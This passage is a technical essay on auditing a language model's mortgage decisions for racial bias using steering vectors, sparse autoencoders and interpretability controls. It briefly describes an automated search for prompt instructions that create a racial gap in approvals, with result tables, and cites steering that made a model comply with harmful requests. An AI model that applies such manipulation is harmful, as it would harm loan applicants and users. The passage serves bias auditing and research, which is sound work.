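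Using labels also means that subtracting one group's average activation from another's will almost always give a vector, even if the groups are names with odd and even numbers of letters. Finding a vector for race is therefore not evidence in itself that the model encodes race. The evidence is the vector's length compared with vectors for other splits, and its effect on the model's decisions. A dictionary search can find nothing, because nobody trained the latents to find race.

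In their work on sentences about Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues used the same interventions with and without labels. They built a labelled dictionary for GPT-2 Small, in which the vector for each attribute value v is the average activation for sentences with that value minus the average for all sentences:

u_v = E[a | v] − E[a]

If the attribute is race, the vector for Black-associated names minus the vector for white-associated names is μ. Some sparse autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences could edit the attributes about as well as the labelled vectors, so a lack of labels need not be a serious handicap. The dictionaries in the mortgage study were at a disadvantage because they were not specific to mortgage applications. A dictionary trained on applications with many different names would be a fairer comparison with μ.

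### The size of the push

At layer 24, μ is about 1% as long as an activation, so steering with α = 40 adds a vector about 40% as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, the activation turns by about 22 degrees. Swapping all the white-associated names for Black-associated ones turns the average activation by only about half a degree.

The effect at α = 40 is a poor guide to the effect at α = 1, which roughly corresponds to an ordinary change of name. Let m be the logit for approval minus the logit for denial, and suppose that steering changes m in proportion to α. If an application with m = 2 flips just as α reaches 40, each unit of α lowers m by 0.05. Changing the name would then lower m to 1.95, and the application would still be approved. Only approvals with m below 0.05 would flip. Such a model would approve the two groups at nearly the same rate, as Gemma did, even if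 it had no mechanism to suppress racial information.

The smallest non-zero α in the study was 5, so Tripathy and Buckmann never tested a push of ordinary size. Even α = 1 would only approximate a change of name, because later layers can still access the original name earlier in the prompt. But plotting m from α = 0 up would show whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly at some large value.

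The shorter placebo vectors gave a smaller push at the same α. A placebo vector a quarter as long as μ would give only a 10% push at α = 40, and would need α = 160 to match the strongest push from μ.

The late-layer vectors have the opposite problem because they are longer than layer 24's own. At layer 46, μ is again about 1% as long as the activation. If activations there are four times as long as at layer 24, layer 46's μ is also four times as long as layer 24's. Adding it to layer 24 at α = 10 then shifts the activation by 40% of its length, the same as adding layer 24's own vector at α = 40. The two vectors flipped all or almost all of the approvals at these strengths.

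Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* by setting the size of the push directly. They divide each steering vector v by its own length, then multiply it by a chosen share c of the average activation length L:

h̃ = h + c·L·v/‖v‖

With c = 0.1, the race vector, a placebo vector and a random vector would each give a 10% push, so any difference in their effects would come from their directions.

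### What a flipped decision proves

A flipped decision proves that the added vector can change the output, but not that the model uses race when it reads an ordinary application, because steering may trigger processing that never happens otherwise. Grant and colleagues found that steering with mean differences, swapping subspaces and reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder all produce activations unlike the model's normal ones. This can be harmless, for example if later layers ignore the unusual part. Unusual activations may weaken the claim that the model normally makes decisions this way, but they don't weaken the claim that a vector can control a decision.

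Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a small example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). It then adds twice the second value to the third, so the output equals x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

The network's activation is (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Patching the second activation into the run on 1, but only along the diagonal between the first two values, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the right answer for an input of 5 by using the second hidden unit, which is always inactive in normal runs.

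They found a similar direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Patching along it removed an average of 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. The average fell to 13.5% when they excluded the part of the direction that cannot reach the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The patches changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also show that the same check would reject a good explanation. In the small network, the third hidden value clearly carries the signal, and patching it from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5. After removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output, the same patch gives only 1.8.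 In their view, these so-called illusions are facts about how networks arrange their activations.

This problem is less likely to affect the mortgage result. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream less prone to it, and μ is a difference between averages of real activations. In the small network, such a difference is always a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so adding it never switches on the second unit.

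But real networks have thresholds. Suppose a later neuron activates only when the strength along μ exceeds 10, and ordinary applications differ by about 1. Changing the name on an application would not activate the neuron, but steering by 40 would.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. This let them identify the interventions that gave the expected answer only because of a planted pathway.

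Checking whether the changed activation looked normal did not help. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance from normal activations had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46, because the false successes tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones did. It worked better to limit each later neuron to the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, and then measure how much of the decision disappeared:

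hidden-pathway contribution = margin lost / typical margin

Suppose steering brings a mortgage application to m = −3, limiting the later neurons to their ordinary range brings it back to −2.5, and a typical margin is 2. The contribution is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so most of the denial remains under that limit.

In unmodified models, at most 0.2% of Liu and Chen's successful mean-difference interventions had a contribution above 1. This is good evidence that such interventions don't usually depend on neurons outside their normal range. But the same check detected at most 2.6% of planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. These experiments used multipliers up to 5, which can't be compared directly with the 40 in the mortgage study because the original difference vectors may have been a larger share of the activation.

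### The layers and the asymmetry

A defender of the mortgage result could reply that a large push does not work at every layer. At α = 40, the push is about 40% of the activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, but it flips decisions only at layer 24. If any large disturbance were enough to make the model deny applications, pushes at late layers should cause denials too.

Adding μ flips approvals only at layers 18 to 24, but this may not show where the model uses race. Late layers have less computation left to disturb. The effect in early layers may be weak because μ starts at zero and could still be too short there for α = 40 to give a large push. Adding a random vector of the same length as μ at the same layers would be a useful control. If it also flipped approvals only at layers 18 to 24, the pattern would show where the model is easily disturbed, not where it uses race.

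The asymmetry is more informative, though not quite in the way Tripathy and Buckmann suggest. They pushed approved white-associated applications towards the Black-associated average and approved Black-associated ones the other way, and expected a model that treats race symmetrically to flip at similar rates in both cases. But the pushes have opposite signs, so if adding μ lowers m, subtracting it should raise m and make an approval firmer. High flip rates in both directions would suggest that a large push disrupts the model whatever its direction.

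| Applications and push | If μ lowers m in proportion to α | If any large push causes denials | Reported for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, white-associated, +μ | Flip | Flip | Nearly all flip |
| Approved, Black-associated, −μ | Stay approved | Flip | Weaker effect, stated only in general terms |
| Denied, white-associated, +μ | Stay denied | Stay denied | Hardly any flip |
| Denied, Black-associated, −μ | Flip if the push is large enough | Stay denied | Hardly any flip |

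A proportional effect fits all four rows if the denials were too strong for steering to reverse. The asymmetry would then mean that μ points towards denial in Gemma's middle layers, and explaining it would not require a separate mechanism that suppresses racial information in only one direction.

In Qwen2.5, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names. On the proportional account, μ probably points towards approval in that model. The two models could have learned opposite associations, but opposite effects would also be unsurprising if μ has no particular connection to creditworthiness. Almost any vector will push m up or down a little, and two unrelated vectors will push it in opposite directions about half the time.

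Steering shows that a direction separating the two groups of names can also shift the model's decision. The regression could not show this because it did not involve the model's output. Length-matched controls would show whether that direction is more effective than others.

### Taking the difference vector apart

Even if μ is unusually effective, steering doesn't reveal how much of it concerns race and how much concerns class, age or region. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which steering a model towards happiness could make it comply with harmful requests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that steering along a single latent, for awareness of gender bias, increased age bias as well.

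Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why running μ through a dictionary's encoder gives misleading answers about what μ contains. They encoded a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma-2-2B, then encoded a vector of zeros. The same latent was strongest both times, at 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros. The second-strongest latent was also the same, at 36.34 and 35.94.

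Nearly all of this activity came from the encoder's learned offsets. These offsets compensate for components that every normal activation contains. The steering vector lacks those components because it is made by subtracting one activation from another, and making it longer does not restore them.

Another problem is that an encoder cannot give a latent a negative strength. In the corrigibility data, 51.2% of the latents that activated on either kind of prompt were stronger on the prompts that Mayne and colleagues subtracted. The steering vector should reduce these latents, but the encoder gives them a value of 0 and may also activate unrelated latents that happen to point the opposite way.

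Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding both sets of activations before subtracting. Tripathy and Buckmann effectively did this when they regressed latent strengths on race, so their search avoids both problems. The regression coefficients are enough to build μ̂, the dictionary's version of the difference vector μ. Mayne and colleagues would also want evidence that μ̂ steers the model as μ does.

One could test whether dictionaries miss what steering detects by steering the mortgage model with μ̂, then with the leftover μ − μ̂, scaled to the same length. The relevant information would be in the dictionary if only μ̂ turned approvals into denials, and in the reconstruction error if only the leftover did.

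If μ̂ worked, the next step would be to test how many latents it needs. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes keeping the k₊ latents with the largest positive differences between two groups and the k₋ with the largest negative differences, and setting the rest to zero. Repeating this with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 latents, always at the same vector length, would show whether the effect comes from a few latents or many.

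Reconstruction errors could still distort the difference between two reconstructions, because subtracting them combines the errors of both. Suppose each error is 30% as long as the activation. Since μ is 1% as long as the activation, the two errors for a pair of applications would have to match to within about one thirtieth of their length for their difference to be smaller than μ. Averaging over 1,500 pairs removes some of this difference, but not the part that varies consistently with race.

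Steering also depends on which latents are chosen. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) cites evidence that ranking latents by their average difference between two groups, as the mortgage search did, often selects ones for punctuation or common words with little meaning. One alternative in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* divides this difference by the sum of the latent's variances in the two groups.

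Hiramatsu and colleagues instead train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between activations. They pair each activation from one set of texts with its nearest neighbour from another, subtract, and look for directions that can reconstruct the differences. They took a vector that made a model's answers less safe and isolated its components related to refusing requests. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour selectively.

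This approach has the strengths of both a difference vector and a dictionary, because it uses labels to form the two sets and divides the result into separate latents. It might separate race from class or region in the mortgage vector, but it would need many more names. Fifteen names per group allow at most 225 pairings, and a small dictionary could learn the individual names instead.

### Known and unknown concepts

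The mortgage search is one of several disappointing results for dictionaries. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on a dictionary's latents did no better than those trained directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations, even when training examples were scarce or some labels were wrong.

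The other evaluation, AxBench, covered 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did, and both prompting and fine-tuning were better at making the model write about them. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders.

Peng and colleagues point out that the researchers in both evaluations specified the concept in advance. For detection, this favours the original activations, because a reconstruction contains less information than the activation it approximates. They argue that dictionaries are more useful when researchers don't know which concept they are looking for. For example, researchers have used dictionaries to find what predicts engagement with news headlines and which concepts a model represents when it adds numbers.

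Race was a known concept in the mortgage study, and every prompt was labelled. Under these conditions, a difference vector or a probe should have an advantage over a single latent for any concept. The failed dictionary search is weak evidence that race is especially hard to localise, because dictionaries often perform worse than simpler methods even on concepts that nobody considers diffuse.

A dictionary can reveal associations that researchers did not think to test. In the clinical study, Ahsan and Wallace searched for race and found associations with cocaine and gunshot wounds, which they had not specified in advance. A probe for race would have given them a direction, but not a list of passages that activate it. The latents that Tripathy and Buckmann discarded could also reveal unexpected associations.

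Dictionaries may also work better for acting on known concepts than early evaluations suggested. Arad and colleagues got better results by selecting latents for their effect on the output, and Peng and colleagues count these gains among increasingly positive results. The gains suggest that some of the earlier poor performance came from choosing the wrong latents.

Once a dictionary search finds an unknown concept, an auditor can also test that concept with labeled examples. Suppose the auditor finds a latent for informal writing that seems to carry part of the effect of a name. The auditor can then write pairs of applications that differ only in formality, compute a difference vector, and test it. Using the dictionary to form hypotheses and labeled examples to test them is better than comparing how well each method finds race.

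### What an auditor can conclude

When an auditor searches for a race latent and finds none, the result applies only to the dictionaries, layers and token positions searched, and to the ranking and labels used. The auditor cannot conclude that the model does not use race, or that it encodes it across many latents.

The result would be more useful if the auditor also measured how weak a signal the search could detect. Liu and Chen could judge their tests because they had planted the pathways themselves. An auditor could similarly choose a latent with a clear meaning, add its direction at strength s to the activations for one group of names, and repeat the search. The smallest s that brings the latent to the top of the ranking is the search's detection limit. If this limit exceeds the length of μ, the search would probably have missed race even if a single latent represented all of it.

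Tripathy and Buckmann propose dual-layer testing, in which auditors test both outputs and internal representations. Regulators could require vendors to show that adding demographic difference vectors at the layers most important to a decision does not systematically change outcomes. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that output tests alone do not satisfy current governance frameworks, including Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which calls for measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases.

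The proposal needs a limit on α. If m changes in proportion to α, any vector with even a slight negative effect will turn every approval into a denial once α is large enough. An effect of −0.05 per unit reverses an approval with m = 2 at α = 40, and an effect of −0.01 reverses it at α = 200. Almost any model that can distinguish the names would therefore fail without a limit, and vendors allowed to choose their own limit could set it low enough for almost any model to pass.

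A better test would fix the size of the push, include length-matched controls, and report the change in m per unit of μ. Auditors could then compare that change with the effect of a legitimate factor. If moving up one credit score bracket raises m by 0.5 and an average change of name lowers it by 0.05, the name change has the same effect on m as dropping a tenth of a bracket. A regulator can judge whether that effect is acceptable much more easily than they can judge a flip rate at α = 40.

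Steering is also an unlikely form of attack, because someone who can add vectors to a lender's model while it runs could replace its answers instead. Changing the prompt is a more realistic attack. Tripathy and Buckmann tested that attack by having another language model search for instructions that would create a racial gap. The table shows approval rates on 500 pairs of applications that the search had not used.

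| Run | Do the instructions mention the applicant's name? | White-associated names approved | Black-associated names approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | No | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | No | 19.6% | 17.8% |

None of the instructions mentions race, but the two with the largest gaps tell the model to consider the applicant's name. An auditor could find this weakness by testing outputs under many prompts, without access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks likewise found racial gaps in hiring decisions by adding realistic context to the prompt.

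Internal tests would be worth the extra effort if they could predict failures that a reasonable range of prompts would miss. For example, models whose decisions are more sensitive to μ might also be easier to bias through prompts or fine-tuning. Tripathy and Buckmann leave this question to future research. Their steering results cover only three models, which is too few to answer it.
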